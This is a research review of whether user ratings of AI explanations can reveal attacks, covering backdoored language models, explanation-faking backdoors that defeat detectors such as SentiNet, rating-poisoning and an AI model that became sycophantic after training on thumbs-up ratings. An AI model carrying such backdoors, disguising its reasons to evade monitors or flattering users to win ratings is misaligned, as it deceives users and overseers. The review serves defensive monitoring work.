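The most direct evidence that people would rate explanations lower during an attack comes from Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*. They planted backdoors in small language models and asked the models to explain their answers. In the main test, they trained Meta's LLaMA 3-8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 500 ordinary reviews and 50 that ended with the trigger word "random". The model then classified 97% of ordinary reviews correctly, but labelled at least 95% of reviews with the trigger as positive, regardless of their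 content.

To get an explanation, the researchers gave the model a review followed by the start of a sentence, such as "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because", and had it complete the sentence. They generated five explanations for each of 100 ordinary reviews and 100 reviews with the trigger.

For ordinary reviews, the model's explanations usually cited sensible evidence, such as the phrase "god awful". When the trigger was added, the model called the same review positive. Its explanations then sometimes described "random" as a fun or creative word, and sometimes cited praise that wasn't in the review. About 17% of the explanations for triggered inputs named the trigger as the reason for the answer.

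OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the explanations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Two people also scored 100 explanations each. The table shows GPT-4o's scores for the model with the one-word trigger.

| Quality | GPT-4o: ordinary | GPT-4o: triggered | Person 1: ordinary | Person 1: triggered | Person 2: ordinary | Person 2: triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.07 | 2.16 | 4.76 | 3.60 | 4.18 | 1.96 |
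| Relevance | 4.48 | 2.01 | 4.89 | 1.13 | 4.91 | 1.14 |
| Coherence | 4.06 | 1.90 | 4.89 | 1.13 | 4.54 | 1.71 |
| Completeness | 3.60 | 1.86 | 4.84 | 4.00 | 4.81 | 2.71 |
| Conciseness | 4.23 | 2.69 | 4.78 | 4.00 | 4.27 | 2.14 |
| Overall | 4.09 | 1.96 | 4.84 | 1.49 | 4.45 | 1.57 |

These differences are far larger than those in most studies of ordinary mistakes. They also depend on what the rater is asked. The first person found the explanations for triggered inputs fairly clear and complete, but almost entirely irrelevant. An operator who asked users only about clarity could miss much of the signal.

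Adding an odd word to the review doesn't explain most of the drop. When Ge and colleagues repeated the test on a model without a backdoor, adding the trigger lowered GPT-4o's overall score for the explanations only from 3.82 to 3.30.

But they didn't compare these explanations with explanations of ordinary wrong answers. There is no good way to explain why a clearly negative review is positive, so a model that had made an ordinary mistake might have written an equally bad explanation. The low scores therefore show that people notice bad explanations of obviously wrong answers, but not that they can tell an attack from any other error.

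Explanations that name the trigger are more useful, because they suggest a cause. If each explanation had an independent 17% chance of naming it, ten explanations would give an 84% chance that at least one did. An analyst who saw several complaints quoting the same irrelevant word would have good reason to test that word.

The gap was smaller in some other settings. When the trigger was a whole sentence added to a tweet, GPT-4o's clarity scores were 3.22 for ordinary inputs and 2.37 for triggered ones. In another test, where the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, the scores were 3.54 and 2.53. A small DeepSeek model had overall scores of 2.90 and 1.93. An alarm for average scores below 3 would therefore have worked for the main LLaMA model, but for the DeepSeek model it would have gone off even on ordinary inputs.

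The two people judged explanations in a laboratory, using detailed written criteria. Users of a live service may not read the explanation carefully or check it against the original text, and triggered inputs would probably be rare. The models were also small, and a more capable one might produce a more convincing justification.

Variation between explanations is another clue to an attack. At least in the classification tasks, the five explanations of each input varied more when the input contained the trigger. A user normally sees only one explanation, but the operator can generate several and compare them.

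### People judging altered images

An explanation can make people more likely to accept the result of an attack. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) altered ImageNet photographs in ways meant to be invisible, which cut an image classifier's accuracy from 77% to 8%. Online workers then said whether the classifier's new label was relevant to the image. Five workers judged each image, and the researchers counted them as agreeing if at least four said yes.

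People who saw the whole altered image agreed with the label for 22% of the successful attacks. Agreement rose to 31% with a LIME explanation, which showed only the eight regions that most supported the label.

Stock and Cisse describe this as a benefit because the explanation made the classifier's mistake easier to understand. But it is a drawback for an operator who hopes users will report attacks, because fewer people objected.

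Some of the people who agreed had some reason to, because the attack often shifted the classifier's attention to something that really was in the photograph. For instance, one image of a jeep included a red cross, and the classifier labelled the altered version an ambulance. In another case, the explanation drew people's attention to a tripod they had apparently overlooked. But sometimes cropping out the surroundings just made a wrong label, such as "torch" or "honeycomb", look plausible.

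People in the experiment saw the cropped image instead of the full one, so the results are a poor guide to systems that show both. With the full photograph, they could have used the rest of the image to reject "honeycomb". They were also judging the label, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated the explanation.

When people could see the whole image, they were better at rejecting these labels than at rejecting the classifier's ordinary mistakes. In a separate test on unaltered photographs, about 58% of the labels that count as wrong in ImageNet were accepted by at least four out of five people. Many of those photographs contained several objects, and the classifier had named a different object from the one in the official label. So errors caused by attacks on images may be unusually easy to see, if someone looks at the image.

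### Detectors that read explanations automatically

An operator can compute explanations privately and train a program to check them for signs of an attack, rather than wait for users to notice a strange one. Unlike users, the program can check every input, including files that only the attacker would otherwise see.

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) did this for images. The method blanks out each pixel in turn and records how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. These scores tend to be more spread out for images altered by an attacker. The researchers think this is because attacks push images into regions where the model is unstable. The simplest version measures the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores and flags images with a large gap. The full version also uses scores from the network's inner layers, which helps it catch attacks that leave the model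 confident in its wrong answer.

The table shows the share of altered images that the full version caught at different false alarm rates. The attack is the Carlini-Wagner method.

| Images and classifier | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7% | 66% | 88% |

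Even the detectors with good results could create a lot of wasted work if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 images are attacks. With the CIFAR-10 detector set to a 1% false alarm rate, the operator would catch 86 of the attacks but also get 999 false alarms, so about 8% of the alerts would be real. The method is also slow, since a CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels to blank out.

A user might not notice the same warning sign. Yang and colleagues say that people can see the difference between the explanations of an original image and its altered version, but a user sees only the altered version.

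Mosca (2024), in *Explainable AI for the Human-Centric Development of NLP Models*, describes two similar detectors for text. They look for attacks that replace a few words with others of similar meaning, so a person may notice nothing odd. One detector learns the patterns of SHAP scores that these attacks produce, an idea that Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai had applied to images in 2020. It outperformed earlier methods on four datasets and needed only about 2,500 training examples. However, its performance dropped steeply when the researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

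The other detector removes each word in turn and calculates

reaction = score of the original answer − highest score of any other answer

using the scores the model gives after the removal. Suppose an attacker changes "funny" to "laughable" in a positive review, and the model now calls the review negative. If removing "laughable" gives scores of 0.5 for negative and 2.0 for positive, the reaction is −1.5. A negative value means that removing this one word would reverse the verdict, which is suspicious if the rest of the review points the other way.

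Mosca and colleagues trained this detector on only two combinations of model, dataset and attack, then tested it on 28. It beat the previous best method in 22 of them, tied in one and did worse in five. Its F1 score was about 9 percentage points higher on average. Making the detector more cautious let it catch over 98% of the attacks and reduced its F1 score by less than 2%. But it may perform poorly on attacks that rewrite whole sentences, because no single word determines the answer in those cases. Attackers who know how the detector works may also be able to evade it.

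Detectors can also use text explanations. Ge and colleagues gave GPT-4o five labelled examples and asked it to decide whether other explanations came from a clean or a backdoored model, and it was right 97.5% of the time. This result doesn't show that GPT-4o could tell from the explanations alone, because the examples included the reviews, and every review labelled as backdoored ended with the trigger word "random". In one of these examples, the explanation was sensible, so the trigger was the main sign of the backdoor.

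GPT-4o probably learned more than that one word, though. With the same examples, it was right 96.5% of the time when the trigger was a sentence instead of a word, and 82% of the time on tweets with the original trigger. But an irrelevant sentence at the end of a review is also easy to spot, so these tests don't show how well GPT-4o would do with the explanations alone.

These detectors show that explanations can contain signs of an attack, which supports half of the argument for ratings. They also weaken the case for relying on users to find those signs. Ratings may still help with new kinds of attack, because people can recognise an absurd reason without training examples.

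### Backdoors that fake the explanation

If an attacker removes the warning sign from an explanation, neither users nor automatic detectors will see it. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) built backdoors that change both a model's answer and its explanation when a trigger appears in the input. Their attacker controls the model's training, and so has more power than one who can only slip a few files into the training data.

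A saliency map often exposes an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier by highlighting the small patch that serves as the trigger. In experiments on images, a disguised backdoor made the explanation look as though the trigger weren't there. When a picture of a dog had the trigger in its corner, the model could label it "automobile" while the explanation still highlighted the dog's head. The trigger worked nearly every time, and accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at about 91% to 92%.

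This defeated SentiNet, a defence that cuts out the part of an image that an explanation highlights and pastes it onto other images. If their labels change too, that part is probably a trigger. In tests by Noppel and colleagues, SentiNet's results separated images with triggers from images without them with at least 97% accuracy for an ordinary backdoor, but at most 66.4% for a disguised one. Guessing would give 50%.

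A person might still catch that disguise, because a dog's head is a strange reason to call something an automobile. With an Android malware detector, the researchers therefore made the explanation list the ten features most common in harmless apps, such as permission to use the internet. An analyst would have noticed if the verdict was "harmless" but the explanation still listed signs of malware.

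The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting what it does. Every malicious app with these addresses got past the detector, and on average 99.9% of the top ten features in the explanation were ones the attacker had chosen. On apps without the trigger, the detector's F1 score barely fell, from 0.68 before the attack to 0.67. An analyst who read one of these explanations would see nothing unusual in the verdict or the features listed, and would have no obvious reason to rate the explanation low.

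Ge and colleagues targeted only their language models' answers. An attacker who controls training could presumably also teach a model to give plausible explanations for triggered inputs, which might remove much of the difference the raters noticed.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An attacker may not need to alter the model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, consider an attacker who can change only how an explanation is written, for instance by changing the system's instructions or rewriting the explanation before the user sees it. The attacker wants people to accept an answer that is already wrong.

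In one study, 205 people judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Each person saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, all with explanations written by a language model. The explanations differed in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer, from 1 to 7.

| Questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.75 | 4.38 |
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
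| Hard | about 4.5 | 4.72 |
| Biology and medicine | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

Overall, people trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the correct ones. Ratings would have been a useful warning on easy questions, but misleading on hard questions and in medicine and business, where people trusted wrong answers more than correct ones.

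Participants said they had based their trust on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

Explanations gained trust most reliably when they used citations and statistics, especially in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language generally did worse. An attacker would therefore do best to imitate an ordinary expert, which would give readers little reason to rate the explanations low.

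The main comparison doesn't show how much of the trust came from persuasive writing, because it also compares wrong answers with correct ones. People might have trusted many of the wrong answers even with plain explanations. Participants rated their trust in the answer, and someone can trust an answer while finding its explanation poor.

In the study, whether the previous answer was correct made no difference to people's trust in the next one, so a single attack probably wouldn't lower the ratings of honest explanations that followed. After ten low ratings in a row for wrong answers, average trust in the next answer was about 2. Fan and colleagues interpret this as trust wearing away, but it may be partly because people who give ten low ratings in a row tend to give low ratings to most things.

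### Spoiling the explanation of a right answer

Attackers can also cause low ratings by altering an input so that the model's output is still right but its explanation is wrong. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a lender's model that correctly rejects an application but appears to do so because of the applicant's race or religion, which would give the applicant good reason to complain.

An attacker might try to get honest users to give low ratings in response to what they see, either to damage a company's reputation or to make real warnings harder to notice among false ones. Submitting fake ratings could have a similar effect.

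An operator could easily misread these complaints. If it checked only whether the answers were right, it would find no errors and might conclude that users were being unreasonable, even though their complaints about the explanations were correct. Over time, the operator might also learn to ignore low ratings, which would help an attacker who later targeted the answers.

Noppel and colleagues suggest another way an attacker could get a warning dismissed. One of their backdoors changes the label and replaces the explanation with a blurry, meaningless pattern. They intend the analyst to conclude that the explanation method has failed and leave the image out of the investigation. A user might well give that explanation a low rating, but the analyst would blame the explanation method instead of the backdoor.

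Checking the same answer with a different explanation method could expose some of these tricks. In Noppel and colleagues' tests, a backdoor built to fool one method often failed to fool another, so a disagreement between methods would be a reason to investigate. It wouldn't prove an attack, because methods often disagree even when no one has tampered with the model. The researchers think an attacker could also train a backdoor that fools several methods at once, but they didn't test this.

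## How can an operator turn ratings into a warning?

An operator can watch for a rise in the share of low ratings instead of reacting to each one. A small attack barely changes that share across a whole service, so the operator would need thousands of ratings to notice it, but about 20 might be enough within the group of inputs the attack affects. Researchers have built and tested several parts of such a system, but there appears to be no published account of a live service using ratings of explanations as a security signal.

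### What to ask

An operator can let users report that the answer is wrong, the reason is bad or the explanation is unclear, and count each kind of complaint separately. Complaints about clarity mostly concern the design of the explanations, but a sudden rise in them is still worth checking, because one of Noppel and colleagues' backdoors replaced the explanation with a meaningless pattern.

Someone who objects to a reason should also be able to mark the part that looks wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed research on how people correct explanations. People tend to pick out the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the rest. Those without expertise are also bad at numerical corrections, such as saying how much a word should count. Asking users to click on the feature that looks wrong is therefore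 likely to work better than asking them for a corrected score.

Asking users whether they are under attack is probably a mistake, but they can report what looks odd and leave analysts to work out the cause. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) found that some people treated any unusual behaviour as a sign of an attack. One participant inferred an attack only because a gauge pointed to red. Another realised that users could distort the gauge's reading themselves by changing the temperature too often.

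### Harsh and lenient raters

Some analysts rate more harshly than others, so an operator can compare the actual number of low ratings with the number those analysts would normally have given. Suppose one analyst gives low ratings to 5% of explanations and another to 30%. If each rates 100 explanations in a month, the operator should expect 35 low ratings. If the harsher analyst rates 150 of the 200 the next month, the operator should expect about 48, even though the model hasn't changed. A count of 48 would therefore be a warning in the first month but not in the second.

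A person's standards can also change. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, people became more lenient towards wrong answers as they saw more of them. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked 107 people to check a simulated face detector over three rounds of 30 images. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round, but people thought it was less accurate in the third round than in the first. In two further experiments, a system sorted textbook passages by subject with constant accuracy, but people thought it was getting better.

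An operator could occasionally show raters cases that experts have already reviewed, to tell whether a shift in ratings comes from a change in the raters or in the model. If ratings of those cases shift too, the raters have probably changed.

### How many ratings an alarm needs

In the earlier example of a system that gets 5% of its answers wrong, users gave low ratings to 11.5% of explanations. Suppose an attack now affects 2% of the traffic, and users give low ratings to 60% of the affected explanations. The overall share of low ratings becomes

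0.98 × 11.5% + 0.02 × 60% = 12.47%

This is a rise of less than one percentage point. Suppose the operator wants an alarm that has a 5% chance of going off when nothing is wrong and an 80% chance of catching the attack. If it knows the normal share of low ratings, p₀, and the share during the attack is p₁, it needs roughly this many ratings:

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

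The operator needs about 6,850 ratings for a warning. If users rate 1% of explanations, the service will have given 685,000 answers by the time it collects that many, including 13,700 to attacked inputs.

The formula divides by the square of the rise, so a rise half as large takes about four times as many ratings to detect. If all the attacked inputs share a feature, such as an unusual file format, the operator can detect the rise more easily by counting ratings for that format separately, because attacked inputs make up a larger share of that group than of the whole service.

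| Share of the group under attack | Ratings needed from the group | Answers given by the whole service in that time | Answers to attacked inputs in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no grouping) | 6,850 | 685,000 | 13,700 |
| 10% | 300 | 150,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 18 | 45,000 | 900 |

For the last row, the formula gives 15 ratings, but it is unreliable for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives 18, with an alarm if at least five of them are low. That alarm goes off by chance 4.8% of the time and catches the attack 83% of the time.

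Grouping cuts the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 380, but it speeds up the warning only about 15-fold, because the group makes up just 4% of the traffic. The attacker still submits 900 inputs before the alarm goes off, so ratings could cut short a long campaign but would be too slow to stop an attacker who needs to get only one malicious file past a detector.

The operator also doesn't know in advance which group to watch. If it watches 100 groups with this alarm, it should expect about five false alarms each time it checks. Making each alarm 100 times stricter would keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but a group with half its traffic under attack would then need about 46 ratings instead of 18. Checking the same group every day causes false alarms in the same way. The calculation also assumes that ratings are independent, so 18 complaints from one customer shouldn't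 count as 18 separate ratings.

The operator can group inputs by the feature that the explanation ranks highest, as well as by sender or file type. If a backdoor has a single trigger and the explanations are faithful, the triggered inputs will tend to fall in the same group, even if nobody had considered that feature a risk. A backdoor designed to produce false explanations would avoid this.

The assumption that 60% of attacked explanations get low ratings is also generous, because Fan and colleagues found that explanations of wrong answers can be persuasive. If only 20% of attacked explanations got low ratings, the operator would need about 220,000 ratings without grouping, or 380 from a group in which half the traffic was under attack. If attacked explanations got low ratings no more often than ordinary ones, the share of low ratings wouldn't rise, and no number of ratings would reveal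 the attack.

### Reviewing an alarm

An attack could cause a rise in low ratings, but so could a batch of new customers, a redesigned screen or an ordinary fault. Reviewers can compare low-rated cases with a random sample of other cases from the same group, ideally without knowing which are which. If users marked a feature as irrelevant, reviewers can change that feature and run the model again. If the decision changes, the model depends on the feature, and the users have found a weakness. If it doesn't, the explanation may be wrong.

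Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think it is safer for developers or in-house experts to judge explanations than for customers, because bad explanations damage customers' trust. But they accept that some faults appear only through users. They suggest asking users about explanations in a separate survey, without saying that the explanations come from the live system. That might protect trust, but it wouldn't suit a rejected loan applicant, who needs to know that the explanation is about a real decision.

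### Repairing the model

If reviewers confirm that the model relies on the wrong thing, users' corrections can help fix it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders and shows which words it uses. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar to change how much a word counts.

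The researchers gave 77 people half an hour to improve a classifier that had learned from ten messages. People who could see and correct the explanations produced classifiers with an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for people who could only label messages. They also labelled an average of 47 messages, compared with 182, and scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked.

However, these classifiers used only a short list of words. When the researchers rebuilt them to use every word in the labelled messages, the classifiers from people who had only labelled messages did better, averaging 0.94 against 0.87. Correcting reasons is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, as they probably would be soon after an operator discovers an attack.

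Users can't adjust a large neural network by dragging a bar, so Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turn users' corrections into training examples. When the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason, the user marks the irrelevant parts of the input. The system then copies the input with those parts changed and the correct label kept, and retrains the model on the copies. For example, if an analyst marked a compression tool as irrelevant in a malicious file, the copies might contain traces of other tools but still be labelled malicious.

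The researchers tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the right answer during training but was random in the test. Without corrections, the model's test accuracy was 48%. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised it to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. The patch works much like a backdoor trigger, so the same method might remove a backdoor. But these results are a best case, because the researchers simulated a user who marked every patch correctly.

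Teso and Kersting also tested whether people notice when a model has a bad reason for its answers. They told 17 students the correct rule for sorting some tiny images, then showed them a model that made mistakes at first but got its last two answers right. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed the model had learned the correct rule. When explanations showed that it relied on the wrong pixels, only 12% did. This is encouraging, though the students knew exactly what a good reason would look like.

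Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used corrections on a real scientific problem. Their neural network could tell healthy sugar beet leaves from diseased ones with 99% accuracy, but explanations showed that it was relying on the gel under the leaves. They retrained it with a penalty for using the background. In simplified form, training minimised

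prediction error + λ × (sensitivity to the parts marked irrelevant)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The retrained network was slightly worse on ordinary images, with 95% accuracy. But when the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, it was right 82% of the time, while the original network was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. With a different replacement background, the retrained network scored 87% and the original 81%.

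An operator that tested such a repair only on ordinary inputs might reject it, because the model would seem to have got worse. Checking only the new explanations could lead the operator to accept a repair that failed, because the penalty directly discourages the model from showing sensitivity to the marked parts. It is better to remove the misleading cue and see whether the model still works, as Schramowski and colleagues did.

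### A system that asks for help

An operator can look for problems without waiting for complaints. In *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, Lalletti and Teso (2024) built a system to detect concept drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or in the right answers to them. The system regularly computes SHAP scores and raises an alarm when they change more than chance would explain. It also queries an expert about explanations that look suspicious.

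A model that relies on a misleading shortcut can hide such changes. Its error rate and explanations may stay much the same while the shortcut works, whatever happens to the other features. The system therefore also checks whether an explanation depends on very few features, by calculating

entropy = −(sum over features of p × log₂ p)

where p is each feature's share of the total influence. Eight equally important features give an entropy of 3, two give 1, and a single feature gives 0. If the entropy is below a threshold, the system asks an expert to mark any features that shouldn't matter, then retrains the model on copies in which those features are random.

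On two datasets with planted shortcuts, the system detected more of the changes in time than a version that never requested help, though it still missed some. It made between 13 and 106 requests over 40,000 examples on one dataset, and at most five over about 45,000 on the other. A 1% rating rate would produce about 400 ratings per 40,000 examples. Lalletti and Teso call these experiments preliminary and didn't test the system against an attacker, who might avoid the entropy check by spreading a trigger over many features.

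### No known live use

None of the 15 debugging studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared took place in a live service. Seven used participants chosen by the researchers, three used online workers, four simulated the users, and one didn't report its setting. Mosca proposes a platform on which people edit explanations to influence deployed language models, but it is meant to give people more control, not to detect attacks. The field study of people looking for signs of attacks is closer to a security use, but the researchers asked participants to diagnose attacks themselves instead of pooling their ratings.

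OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, but these rate answers rather than explanations. The company describes using them to compare and train models, not to look for attackers.

### How giving feedback affects users

Asking for feedback can change how people see a system, and therefore how they rate it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments, each with 180 people, using models that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. When the model was right about 76% of the time, explanations made people more frustrated, and being able to give feedback made them less frustrated. Of the people who saw explanations, 81% said the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none. When the model was right 94% of the time, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on frustration.

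An operator that shows explanations of a weak model should therefore give people a way to respond. But the explanations may not improve the responses. After the first experiment, the researchers used people's feedback to update the model. Its accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points when people named important words and by 7.1 when they corrected its answers, but whether they had seen explanations made a difference of less than 0.2 points.

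Some users may not report a fault because they expect the model to fix itself. In the first experiment, 53% of the people who couldn't give feedback still thought the model would correct an earlier mistake.

Giving feedback can also make a system look worse. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that people who corrected a face detector trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. The effect on trust looks uncertain, because the researchers' larger 2026 version of the experiment found no significant difference. However, compared with people who only said whether the detector was right, people who redrew the boxes around faces were more likely to think it had got worse. The researchers found no such effect of detailed feedback in their text experiments. They suspect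 that correcting an obvious mistake makes it more memorable, while suggesting which words matter feels more like teaching the system one's own views.

An operator that starts asking for more detailed feedback should therefore recalculate the normal share of low ratings, or it might mistake the effect of the new form for an attack. It should also show people that their feedback has had an effect. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the device seemed to ignore it.

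### Fake ratings

Small groups make an attack easier to see, but they are also easier to manipulate with fake ratings. In the half-attacked group, the operator would expect about six low ratings out of 18. An attacker who added 38 fake high ratings would bring the share of low ratings back to the normal 11.5%. In a group not under attack, about four fake low ratings would often set off the alarm.

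Operators can make this harder by counting only one rating per customer in each group, giving less weight to new accounts, and checking how each account rates cases that experts have already reviewed. Using only ratings from a panel of trusted analysts would be even safer, but the panel would see fewer cases.

Fake ratings are more dangerous if the operator also trains its model on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could change what small open models told everyone else after training on the feedback. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary examples raised the share of false answers from 34% to about 73%. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes rather than their share of the total, so many honest users may offer less protection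 than operators assume.

The attack was much weaker when the models had to answer in their own words. The models mostly didn't learn false facts unless the researchers used thousands of malicious votes, though the models did learn to write less secure code. Commercial services may also have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

### Ratings as a guide for attackers

Ratings can also show attackers where a model is weak. If a public page showed that complaints were concentrated on files made with a certain compression tool, a malware author would know which tool to try first. Grouped ratings summarise what many knowledgeable people have noticed about the model's mistakes, while an explanation describes only one decision. An attacker might not be able to work out the same pattern from queries alone, especially if the operator limits queries.

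Nobody appears to have measured how much access to detailed ratings would help attackers. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping these ratings private until it has fixed the problem. Keeping them private conflicts with showing users that their feedback matters, but a private reply to the person who complained would reveal less than a public list of known weaknesses.

### Training on ratings

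A model trained on ratings can learn to please the raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

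Ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

But user feedback also seems to have helped expose the problem. OpenAI monitored early use of the new model, including feedback, and saw within two days that something was wrong. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

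Training a model on ratings of its explanations could make security worse. The model might learn to give reasons that people like, whether or not they are its real reasons. Low ratings would then become rarer even if the model made as many mistakes as before, and they would stop working as a warning without anyone noticing. An operator can reduce this risk by using ratings only to choose cases for review, and by training the model on corrections that reviewers have checked.
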